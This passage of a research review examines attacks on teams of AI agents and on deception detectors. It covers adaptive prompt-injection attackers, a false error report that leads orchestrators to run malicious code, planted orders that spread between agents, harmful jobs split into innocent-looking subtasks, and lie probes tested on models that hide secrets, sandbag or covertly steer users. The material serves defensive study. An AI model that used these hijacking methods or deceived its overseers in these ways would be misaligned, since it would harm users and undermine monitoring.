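Adaptation can also happen across runs. In *Evo-MARL* (2025), a training method for agent teams, a program makes many variants of an attack, keeps the ones that work against the team, and uses them to produce the next generation. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the attackers by reinforcement learning. An attacker gets a reward when the team's final output is unsafe, while the defenders, the team's ordinary agents, get theirs for safe output and correct work. Both sides improve together, so the defenders can't just memorize a fixed list of attacks.

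Pan and colleagues tested the method on three-agent teams using small Qwen 2.5 models. Attacks succeeded less than 20 percent of the time against the trained defenders and up to 38 percent against the alternatives, which included versions of Huang and colleagues' Challenger and Inspector. Training also raised accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 3.67 points, so at least some teams became safer without losing accuracy.

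However, the test used three existing attack methods, not the attackers that had trained alongside the defenders. The result shows that training against adaptive attackers helps against attacks that weren't part of that training. It doesn't show how the defenders would do against a new attacker that could study them and keep trying, which is what a deployer would most want to know.

### How far fixed attacks overstate robustness

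The best evidence on adaptive attackers comes from experiments with single agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the general case that stronger adaptive attacks get past defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It tries an attack on the target model, reads the result, and revises the attack.

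OpenAI replayed human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, and none succeeded. When GPT-Red could revise its attacks in the same kind of scenario, some succeeded, at a rate below 4 percent. The fixed test alone would therefore have suggested that the model was perfectly robust. The gap is small, though, and Wallace and colleagues note that their test overstates the success of real attackers because it leaves out the other protections around a deployed model. OpenAI was also testing its own product, which it had trained against GPT-Red's attacks.

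Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating the value of feedback. GPT-5.5, attacking the older GPT-5.1, did about as well as human attackers when it had to write a single attack. It did better when it could test its attempts on the target first. In a separate experiment, an attacker that revised its attempts one after another beat one that made the same number of independent attempts, so the gain didn't come only from having more tries.

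More tries do matter by themselves. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker that makes 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, even if it learns nothing between them. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks may resist every attack, but a saboteur that works on hundreds of tasks has many more chances to succeed than it gets in a test with one attempt per problem.

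A fixed test can still be demanding, because its difficulty depends on the attacks in it. Wallace and colleagues also replayed sets of attacks kept out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest ones, and GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89 percent of them. It did better against the live attacker in the other scenarios, but the tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

All of this evidence concerns outsiders attacking one agent. It supports the principle that fixed tests overstate robustness, but it doesn't show by how much they do so in a team with a saboteur. A direct test would give McAllister and colleagues' malicious engineer several attempts at each problem. In one version it would see the reviewer's report on its last attempt, and in the other it would start fresh each time. The difference in damage would show how much the saboteur gained from learning rather than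 from extra attempts.

### Whether crude attackers are the common case

One argument for fixed tests is that many real attackers are crude. An outsider who plants the same text on a thousand web pages may know nothing about the teams of agents that read it, and the agents it hijacks may behave clumsily. Fixed tests would describe those cases reasonably well. Their results are also somewhat encouraging, since AgentXposed caught most undisguised saboteurs and Wiesmeier and colleagues' leader rejected most obvious errors.

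The reply is plausible for hijacking, but none of these experiments measures how common crude attackers are. Even if the large majority are crude, the few that adapt may cause most of the damage. Suppose nine in ten compromised agents are crude and each lowers its team's score by 2 points, while one in ten adapts and lowers it by 30. The average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 points, of which 3 come from the adaptive minority. A test with only crude saboteurs would show an average loss of 2 points.

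The mix also changes when a deployer acts on the results, because if a filter stops crude attacks, a higher share of those that get through are skilled. Crude attackers can also copy what skilled ones discover, and GPT-5.5's results suggest that an attacker can now get useful revisions from an ordinary model without training a special one.

Failing a fixed test is much stronger evidence about a team's design than passing one. An adaptive adversary can always begin with the crude attack, so a design that loses badly to crude sabotage is very unlikely to withstand a capable attacker that is willing to use it.

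The reply doesn't help much with misaligned agents, because they know the team from working in it and read their teammates' objections as they arrive. Whether such an agent would use those objections to hide better depends on its aims and abilities, and experiments with a fixed-policy saboteur can't provide evidence about either.

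## Agents hijacked through the content they read

A hijacked agent starts out honest, whereas most of the saboteurs so far had a harmful instruction from the start. Suppose a user asks an agent team to summarize a web page, and the page contains hostile text that an outsider wrote for agents to read. The agent that opens the page may pass the text to its teammates as part of its findings, and one of them may act on it. The team can then do serious harm even though none of its agents has a harmful aim.

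### Hijacking a team with a false error report

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested such attacks on three frameworks for building agent teams: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with three methods of choosing which agent acts next. In Magentic-One and Selector, an orchestrator agent chooses at each step, while Round Robin calls the agents in a fixed order.

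The attack exploits the status reports that agents use to coordinate. In the simplest version, a user asks the team to show what is in a file. The file-reading agent finds what looks like an error message saying that the file has to be run as a program, and reports this to the orchestrator. To complete the user's request, the orchestrator tells the code-running agent to run the file, and the program inside gives the attacker remote control of the computer. In the web version, a web page first causes the team to download the file.

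Triedman and colleagues call this a case of the confused deputy, a computer-security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate permissions. The reading agent makes the outsider's request look like a trusted teammate's report.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which the main web attack succeeded, with 60 runs for each team and model. The last row shows how often a team ran malicious code when the user directly asked for it.

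| Team | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| CrewAI | 62 | 43 | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 |
| Direct request, average of teams | 0 | 6 | 37 | 41 |

Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45 to 64 percent for the five kinds of team, but the rates in the table average 49 to 77 percent. They seem to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files.

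The OpenAI models provide the best evidence that a team can be hijacked even if its agents refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked for it, and three older prompt-injection templates failed almost every time. Yet in every team, GPT-4o ran the code in more than half of the web attacks. The Gemini results are less informative because those models often ran malicious code on request.

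But the team structure may not be the whole cause. The older templates were written to override an agent's task, whereas the false error offers a way to complete it, so the new wording might also work on an agent working alone. The baselines don't test this. In earlier work cited by *When Child Inherits* (2026), a paper on how injections move through agent networks, malicious requests from a peer agent could succeed with models that resisted the same injection sent directly. This suggests that the route matters as well as the wording.

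Individual runs show how a team can get around a refusal. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

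The exact success rates probably won't carry over to other systems, because the models date from 2024 and small changes in the attack had large effects. With GPT-4o, the web attack succeeded against MetaGPT 90 percent of the time, but a malicious local file succeeded only 8 percent of the time. The attack method is more likely to carry over, because it relies on agents acting on error reports, and a team that never did so would fail at many ordinary tasks.

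### An instructed manipulator as a stand-in

In BAD-ACTS, a benchmark by Nöther and colleagues, the prompted adversary stands in for an agent already compromised by an injection. In most of the five environments, which include a travel planner, a personal assistant and a software company, the prompt describes the adversary as an undercover agent and instructs it not to raise suspicion. The prompt often adds that the adversary may have to convince the other agents that the harmful act is relevant to the task.

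An injected agent would know much less than a prompted adversary. It would have no reason to hide anything and might not understand that the act was harmful. In the software company, the prompt also describes the adversary as testing the security of agents in a simulation, which gives it an innocent motive much like that of McAllister and colleagues' mischievous engineer.

The adversary's position in the team matters too. Nöther and colleagues found that planners and other coordinating agents were the most effective adversaries, while specialists such as browsing and weather agents were weaker. They suggest that this is because handing out tasks is a planner's normal role, whereas a dangerous request from a specialist is unusual. An outsider usually hijacks an agent that reads outside content, which is often a specialist. The headline success rates therefore probably overstate what such an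 agent could persuade its teammates to do, since they include acts that only a planner could bring about.

Triedman and colleagues' attack avoids this weakness because the file-reading agent only reports an error, which is part of its job. A demand for a bank transfer from the same agent would seem odd.

Nöther and colleagues conclude that adversarial agents are much more effective than malicious text in a tool's output. This holds for most models overall, but not in the personal-assistant team, where corrupted tool output succeeded more often than the instructed adversary with four of the six models tested both ways. With Qwen3, corrupted tool output succeeded 74 percent of the time and the adversary 20 percent. The adversary may have been at a disadvantage there, because that team's published prompts also list the travel planner's agents as its teammates, apparently by mistake. Even so,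 the result is further evidence that a prompted adversary isn't always the worst case.

### A planted message that spreads

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real hijack. The researchers simulated a chemistry lab run by seven agents, including a manager, a literature reviewer and a robot operator. They gave the manager an ordinary research task. After the team had processed two messages, they sent one agent a message designed to get the lab to destroy its own equipment. The agents kept their original roles throughout.

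The researchers chose the target at random but left out the manager, because it had too much authority, and the robot operator, because it would probably have carried out the instruction itself instead of passing it on. They used 12 versions of the message, three times each, with five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

In one run, the message presented the harmful work as an urgent job for a customer. The agent that received it told a colleague to stop other projects, the colleague told the manager, and the manager told the robot operator to get ready. Each agent wrote its own version of the order, so a filter that searched for the original wording would have missed the later versions. The agents seem to have passed the order on because they thought it was legitimate work.

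Peigné and colleagues tested four defenses, each applied to every agent. Two were safety instructions. The passive one told agents to watch for suspicious messages, and the active one also told them to warn the others. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent only refused the request, while in the active one it also alerted the other agents. The vaccines described a different kind of attack from the one in the test.

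To measure side effects, the researchers also sent agents odd but harmless requests and counted how often the agents agreed. The table gives averages for the five models.

| Defense | Runs in which the lab survived | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
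| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The "security tax" of the title therefore comes from the instructions, not the vaccines. In the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both kinds of instruction prevented every disaster, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92 percent to 26 percent with the passive instructions and 17 percent with the active ones. The evidence that the vaccines interfere less with harmless requests is much stronger than the evidence that they protect better, because the active vaccine's lead over the passive instructions is only five runs, with 180 runs per defense.

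The averages also obscure cases where a defense failed. With GPT-3.5, safety instructions made the lab less likely to survive (86 percent without them, 72 and 67 percent with them). With GPT-4o-mini, the lab survived half the time both without a defense and with the passive vaccine, but 86 percent of the time with the active one. As Peigné and colleagues acknowledge, accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, since it doesn't measure how well the team does its research.

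### How the three designs differ

| | Triedman and colleagues | Nöther and colleagues | Peigné and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the compromised agent knows | The user's request and a false error | The harmful act, its teammates' roles and the need to avoid suspicion | Its job, its past messages and a false order |
| How long the compromise lasts | From reading the content until the team runs the code | The whole run, up to 50 turns | From the planted message until the run ends or the agents drop the matter |
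| Whether it spreads | The false error reaches other agents as a status report | Teammates may perform the act but don't take on the adversary's goal | Agents reword the order and send it on |
| What teammates could notice | An error that calls for running an unknown file | A request that doesn't fit the task | A sudden order unrelated to the project |

Only Nöther and colleagues' design has one clearly bad member. In Triedman and colleagues' attack, one agent reads the false error, another decides to act on it, and a third does the damage. Removing any one of them would leave the hostile file in place for the next agent that opened it. In Peigné and colleagues' lab, one agent receives the message first, but others may be repeating the order by the time anyone suspects that agent.

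A real compromise can also last longer than the ones in all three designs. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of known injection attacks, describes some that leave an implant that keeps the agent compromised in later sessions. An agent with hostile text in its long-term memory would resemble a prompted adversary more closely, because the harmful instruction would be there from its first message.

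### Which defenses reach a hijack

In peer challenge, teammates question an agent's work, as in Huang and colleagues' Challenger defense. This could help against a hijack, but only if teammates question what the agent proposes to do. Checking whether the file-reading agent was telling the truth would not be enough, because it really did see an error message. A teammate would have to ask whether the team should run an unknown file at all. None of the three designs tests whether a hijacked agent would drop its proposal sooner than a prompted adversary when challenged. The AutoGen run in which one agent refused and another went ahead shows that an objection doesn't help unless it stops the rest of the team.

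Message review may also miss hijacked agents. Huang and colleagues' Inspector looks for deliberate errors, and Nöther and colleagues' Guardian Agent looks for an agent behaving as an adversary. An honest agent that repeats what it read may show no sign of either.

Checking the content of messages and tool outputs seems more promising than verifying who sent them. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a team of six agents that analyzed financial documents, in experiments with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. When the agents had only safety instructions, attacks through malicious text in tool outputs succeeded 43 percent of the time. Adding cryptographic signatures to the agents' messages did not change that rate, because a signature proves who sent a message, not whether the sender had read malicious text. Checking each agent's inputs and outputs, partly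 with a classifier that looks for instructions hidden in data, cut the rate to 9.5 percent.

These figures come from older models and a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker that adapts would probably succeed more often. False error messages are also hard for such a classifier to detect, since many genuine ones tell the reader what to do next.

Some other results are puzzling. Signing messages cut the success rate of injections sent between agents from 31 to 2.8 percent, although a hijacked agent would sign its messages with a valid key. The content checks left the rate at 31 percent, even though Paul and Nandy say the checks covered every message between agents.

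Limiting each agent to the tools its role requires would stop a hijacked browsing agent from running code itself. It would do little against the false error, because the agent that runs the file has permission to run code. In Paul and Nandy's test, these limits reduced successful attacks through tool outputs only from 43 to 34 percent.

Vaccination addresses hijacking most directly, because it gives agents practice in recognizing a hostile message, whoever passes it on. Peigné and colleagues' results are encouraging, but all of their attacks were suspicious orders, and an agent that remembers refusing a strange order might still accept an error that looks routine.

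The repair step that worked so well for McAllister and colleagues would catch almost none of these attacks, because it corrects the team's final code and a hijack can do damage while the team is still working.

### Subtasks that hide the harm

A team can also miss a danger just by dividing up the work. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 300 computer tasks in which the user's request is innocent and the harm comes from content the agent comes across or from the result of its actions. For example, an email may ask the agent to install a script that turns out to be malware. None of the agents in these tests has harmful instructions.

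Claude 4.5 Sonnet, working alone, did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73.0 percent of the tasks. In a team where GPT-5 divided up the work and Sonnet operated the screen, the rate was 92.7 percent. Part of the increase may come from the team being allowed up to 25 steps on the screen, compared with 15 for Sonnet alone.

A follow-up test isolates the effect of the subtasks. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but that the agent team had never refused. They gave Sonnet, again alone, either the user's original request or the full list of subtasks that GPT-5 had written. Sonnet caused harm on 12 of the 43 tasks (27.9 percent) with the original request and on 34 (79.1 percent) with the subtasks.

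The subtasks had apparently lost the information that made the original request look risky. To check this, the researchers asked Sonnet to work out the user's goal from the subtasks and write it as a single instruction. With that instruction, the harm rate was 86.1 percent, so the harm can't be due only to detailed steps making a model more obedient. The 51-point gap is larger than it would be on typical tasks because the researchers chose tasks on which Sonnet and the team had behaved differently.

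Larger subtasks made the planner, GPT-5, refuse more often. In a test of 80 tasks, it refused 5 when each subtask allowed at most two steps and 15 when it had to hand over the whole task at once. Sonnet, which carried out the subtasks, refused only one or two tasks at any subtask size. The planner therefore provided most of the protection, but that protection was still weak.

This finding exposes a gap in experiments where the saboteur does the damage itself. The engineer in McAllister and colleagues' experiment plants a bug deliberately, so the model can refuse the role. A hijacked planner could divide a harmful job into steps that look harmless, and the agents carrying them out would have little reason to refuse. Nöther and colleagues found that planners make the strongest adversaries, which fits this explanation, although they attribute the result to the planner's authority.

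A designer could send the user's original request along with each subtask. Sonnet's lower harm rate with the original request suggests that this might help, but the follow-up test didn't combine the request with a subtask. Sending the request wouldn't help when it gives no hint of danger, as when a user asks only to see what is in a file.

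## Deception on instruction compared with deception without it

Monitors that read only an agent's messages can miss a deceptive agent whose messages look ordinary. A detector can instead use the model's internal activity as it writes. If lying left the same internal trace whether or not anyone ordered it, researchers could build a detector from prompted adversaries and use it on misaligned agents. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on this question, all from single models rather than teams.

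### How a probe works and how researchers score it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is lying. The most common kind calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

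where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b so that known lies score close to 1 and known honest answers close to 0. The weights define a direction, and activations that lie further along it get a higher score.

AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

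Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, the score above which a response is flagged as a lie. It is the average of the share of lies that score above the threshold and the share of honest answers that score below it. A probe that flags nothing is right about every honest answer and wrong about every lie, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A probe with a good AUC can still have poor balanced accuracy if its threshold is too high or too low.

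### Ordered and unordered lies in one model

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contains a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. For instructed deception, the prompt also includes an order to deceive. In one example, the model operates a fleet of delivery vehicles and is ordered to lie about whether a vehicle finished its delivery without human help. For spontaneous deception, the prompt includes a motive to deceive but no order. In one example, the model compiles a factory's safety logs after a faulty guard injured a worker, and is told that reporting this will lead to heavy fines.

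GPT-4.1 mini sorted the spontaneous answers into honest answers, fabrications (false statements) and omissions (leaving out facts the user needed). Luikham labeled each instructed answer according to the instruction the model was given.

In each setting, Luikham subtracted the average activations of honest answers from those of deceptive ones to get a "deception direction". The cosine between the two settings' directions (1 if identical, 0 if at right angles) was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. The directions in the two settings therefore partly overlap, but a large part of each is separate.

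The table shows the balanced accuracy of probes trained on each kind of deception.

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.00 | 0.89 (best version) |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A probe trained on instructed deception can apparently detect spontaneous deception almost as well as one trained on spontaneous deception. But the 0.89 comes from the best of several versions, and an experimenter who had only instructed lies would have had trouble identifying that version. Probes trained and tested on instructed lies scored 1.00 at all five layers that Luikham lists, so the instructed data did not indicate which layer to use. In the same set of runs, the version that transferred best scored 0.87 on spontaneous lies at one of those layers and 0.50 at two others.

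Probes trained on instructed deception also failed to tell the types of spontaneous deception apart. They correctly classified 16 percent of fabrications and 39 percent of omissions, while random guessing among the three categories would get a third right. Probes trained on spontaneous deception correctly classified 93 percent of fabrications and 77 percent of omissions.

Luikham also tested whether the directions affect behavior by adding them to the model's activations as it wrote. On the spontaneous prompts, the average fabrication score rose from 6 out of 100 to 85 with the instructed direction and to 46 with the spontaneous one. Subtracting either direction reduced omissions. These results are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the probe scores, because a probe can succeed by detecting something that only accompanies lying.

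Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception produces a weaker signal, so a probe that can detect it can also detect the stronger signal of instructed deception. A simpler explanation for some of the asymmetry is that a probe trained on instructed deception can get a perfect score by detecting the instruction to lie, which the spontaneous prompts don't contain. All of these results come from one model and from scenarios that GPT-5 mini wrote, and Luikham did not confirm that the scenarios were realistic.

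### A detector that missed nearly all spontaneous lies

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues got a much worse result in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (July 2026). They used DolusChat, a dataset in which an AI system has sensitive information and a user asks a question that bears on it. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters wrote truthful and deceptive answers. Most of the deceptive answers came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive, but 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 came from prompts without one.

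For each model, the researchers trained one probe on the dataset's ready-made answers and another on answers the model had written itself. They measured how often a deceptive answer scored higher than the truthful answer to the same question. This measure, a version of AUC, was 0.90 to 1.00 for prompted deception and 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous deception. At the threshold used, the detector flagged 9 percent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 percent of the larger model's.

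Hollinsworth and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. In one case, a religious leader asks a logistics system whether donated shipments are safe, and the system has information that explosives got through its checkpoint. In the supposedly deceptive answer, the system discloses this in nearly the same words as in the truthful one.

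Wrong labels could therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If a probe ranks real lies correctly 95 percent of the time and ranks honest answers mislabeled as lies at chance, about half of the answers labeled as spontaneous lies would have to be honest for the AUC to fall to 0.72, and more than nine in ten for it to fall to 0.53.

### Why the two results differ

Model size can't be the main reason, since both studies include a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The choice of measure isn't the reason either, because Luikham's best transfer to spontaneous deception had an AUC of 0.92.

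The prompts and answers are a more likely cause. Luikham's example questions each concern a single fact, which an answer either discloses or doesn't, and Luikham dropped answers that mixed fabrication and omission equally. The DolusChat questions are more open, and many of the long answers disclose some facts while playing down others. The DolusChat probes also used only the last token of the answer, whereas Luikham's best probes used tokens from the whole response. A misleading sentence in the middle of a long answer may leave little trace at the last token, although neither study tested this.

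The July test is also stricter because it uses a truthful answer to the same question as the comparison. Luikham's honest and deceptive answers seem to come from different scenarios, so a probe could do well partly by recognizing scenarios that tempt the model to lie. But one of Luikham's results counts against this. Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored only 0.53 at the end of the prompt, after the model had read the whole scenario but before it began to answer.

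The probes may also have learned different things from their training data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and tested existing probes on the answers. One probe was built by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest. On Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUC of 0.86 when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed the character's prompt. When both followed the character's prompt, its AUC fell to 0.44, which suggests it had been detecting the prompt more than the lie.

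In another test, the model had to solve a problem such as 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The probes compared a correct answer that broke this formatting rule with a wrong answer that followed it. All but one of the existing probes scored below 0.5, and a probe trained on DolusChat scored 0.03, so it almost always ranked the wrong answer as more honest.

This shortcut doesn't explain the July result, because a probe that classifies obedience as honesty should do badly on instructed lies, and the DolusChat probes did well on them. The shortcut does show that a high score on one dataset is weak evidence that a probe tracks lying. Better training data can help. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the prompt requires a wrong answer, and the resulting probe had an AUC of 0.98 on the characters' answers under either kind of prompt. They designed those examples to remove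 the shortcuts they knew about, so the probe could still rely on others.

### Lies that come from training

A model given a motive in its prompt still differs from one that training has made misaligned. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 model organisms to have a secret and deny it, then tested detectors on them. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false.

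To make each model organism, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the hidden behavior, collected the model's responses to it, had GPT-5.5 edit them lightly, and trained the model on the edited responses with the prompt removed. Some of the organisms assume, without disclosing it, that the user is a woman. When one of them is asked to translate a sentence about the user's day into French, it uses the feminine "allée". When asked directly, it claims to have no information about the user's gender, although it writes in its reasoning that it does.

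The researchers also prompted ordinary models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. The table compares scores on these prompted lies with scores on the trained lies. The prompted-lie scores are for the models from which the researchers made the organisms.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted | Median balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
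|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Researchers train the Apollo probe on the model's activations when it is instructed to be honest or deceptive. For the Did-You-Lie probe, they ask the model whether it has just lied and use the activations at its yes-or-no answer. Unrelated Questions uses the probabilities that the model assigns to yes and no on 50 irrelevant questions, rather than a probe.

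The Apollo probe failed partly because of its threshold. Its balanced accuracy was near chance at 0.52, even though its AUC of 0.75 was well above chance. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers kept only runs in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

The drops in the table could come from the training or from the type of lie, since denying a secret is unlike giving a wrong trivia answer. Cooney and colleagues separated the two for the gender secret by giving untrained models the original prompt. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions did poorly even without the training, so the type of lie was already a problem for them. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its drop. Of these studies, this control comes closest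 to changing the source of a lie while keeping its content the same.

The organisms may still be easier to detect than a model that became misaligned in ordinary training. Cooney and colleagues point out that models trained on prompted responses probably keep some similarity to prompted models. All 13 organisms also come from two closely related Qwen models.

### Better probes on the same organisms

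In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results, including on seven of the organisms from Cooney and colleagues. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. In nearly all the transcripts, the false statement contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, so the researchers could label it without knowing what the model believed.

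Researchers asked each model organism about a hidden goal that it had or one that it lacked. It denied having the goal in both cases, so only the first denial was a lie. They then removed the reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for a yes and a no. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, about 0.82 on the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at math.

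This weakens any claim that probes trained on other kinds of lie can't detect lies that come from training. The earlier failures may have come from narrow training data and small probes. But much of the improvement could come from asking a good follow-up question. A baseline that compares how likely the model itself is to answer yes or no to that question had a median AUC of 0.91 over the eight organisms, about the same as the paper's new high-capacity probe.

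They also tested falsehoods that no prompt had ordered. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This test used only answers that a judge rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which may explain why the result seems to directly contradict Hollinsworth and colleagues' July study. Both results could be correct if probes can detect plain falsehoods told without an order to lie but miss partial disclosures and euphemisms.

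The probe's success on the eighth organism depended on which kind of user the model was serving. The researchers trained the model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to treat users of the free version normally. When the model denied this goal to a business customer, the probe caught 94 percent of the lies, with a 2 percent false-alarm rate. When it denied the same goal to a free user, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the denials, so an inspector who tested the model only as a free user would find almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model may, in some sense, not believe it has the goal when it is serving free users.

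### Are there clear examples of strategic deception?

All of these scores depend on researchers knowing which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

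Strategic deception can be hard to distinguish from an automatic response. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may understand that its owner will think it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining works. Seeing whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is skeptical could help an observer tell which. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so without aiming to mislead her.

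Role-play causes another problem. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a published test prompt in which a secret service agent has a reason to lie to the president about a security breach. The model lied, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to deny this. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its false claim was an honest mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it.

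These problems also apply to the 2026 studies. Llama may have treated Luikham's factory scenario as a story about a dishonest safety officer. If so, its "spontaneous" lies would be closer to instructed ones, which might help explain why the probes transferred so well.

Cooney and colleagues and *Telling FIBS* avoid part of the difficulty by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Smith and colleagues consider this useful, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. For example, Cooney and colleagues found that the organism that does badly at math reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new math problems, which suggests that the hidden belief is real. The later probes had an AUC of only 0.63 on its denials, but 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behavior. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues argue that without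 the example, the model may not believe it has the goal. The low score could also mean that the probe missed a real lie, and deciding between these explanations would require evidence about the belief that doesn't come from the probe.

A detector can still be useful without identifying strategic deception, since false information can harm a team whatever the motive behind it. Cooney and colleagues similarly think current detectors could contribute to a wider investigation of a model but are far from supporting confident claims about its beliefs. The argument from harm supports using a detector to send suspicious messages to a human, but not clearing an agent because its probe score was low.

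### Detectors of malicious teammates

A detector that has passed tests only on prompted adversaries may keep most of its accuracy on uninstructed lies, as in Luikham's best case, or almost none, as in the July study. Its score on instructed lies doesn't predict which will happen. A developer would also need to test it on uninstructed and trained lies, using honest and deceptive answers to the same prompts.

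Even a probe that transfers well from instructed to spontaneous deception can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Luikham's probe, trained on instructed deception, caught about 82 percent of spontaneous lies at its best layer and wrongly flagged about 3.5 percent of honest answers. If one message in a thousand were a lie and these rates held in a working team, only about one flag in 43 would be correct. This problem doesn't show up in tests that use equal numbers of lies and honest answers.

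Some harmful teammates wouldn't be lying. An agent that repeats a planted error message is reporting what it read, and the Codex saboteur that enforced false "scientific standards" seems to have accepted them. Even a perfect lie detector would pass both. It would also miss a planted bug, because a bug isn't a statement, although the saboteur would have to lie or confess if someone asked about it.

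Of these tests, the one in *Telling FIBS* comes closest to testing a working saboteur. The best probe detected when an agent with access to tools was pursuing a hidden side task with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But the researchers had instructed the agent to pursue the side task, so this result is also about a prompted adversary. The agent was also working alone.

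None of the studies follows a lying model through a conversation with teammates who question it, or compares prompted, hijacked and misaligned members of the same team. The models in these comparisons that lied spontaneously or were trained to lie had not been trained to evade a probe. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which an outside company can get for open-weight models but usually not for models it rents from a developer. A team that mixes models would need a separate probe for each model.

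Researchers could model the missing comparison on Cooney and colleagues' control. They could give one team member a secret by prompt in some runs and by training in others, have its teammates ask the same questions each time, and apply the same detector to its replies. A third set of runs, in which the team member reads the secret in a document, would cover hijacking too.

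## Agents made misaligned by training

Cooney and colleagues trained each of their lying models to keep one particular secret. Training can also make a model behave harmfully without a malicious prompt, in ways its developers never specified. Such a model is closer to a misaligned agent than any prompted adversary is, but researchers have rarely put one in a team with other agents.

### How narrow training makes a model broadly harmful

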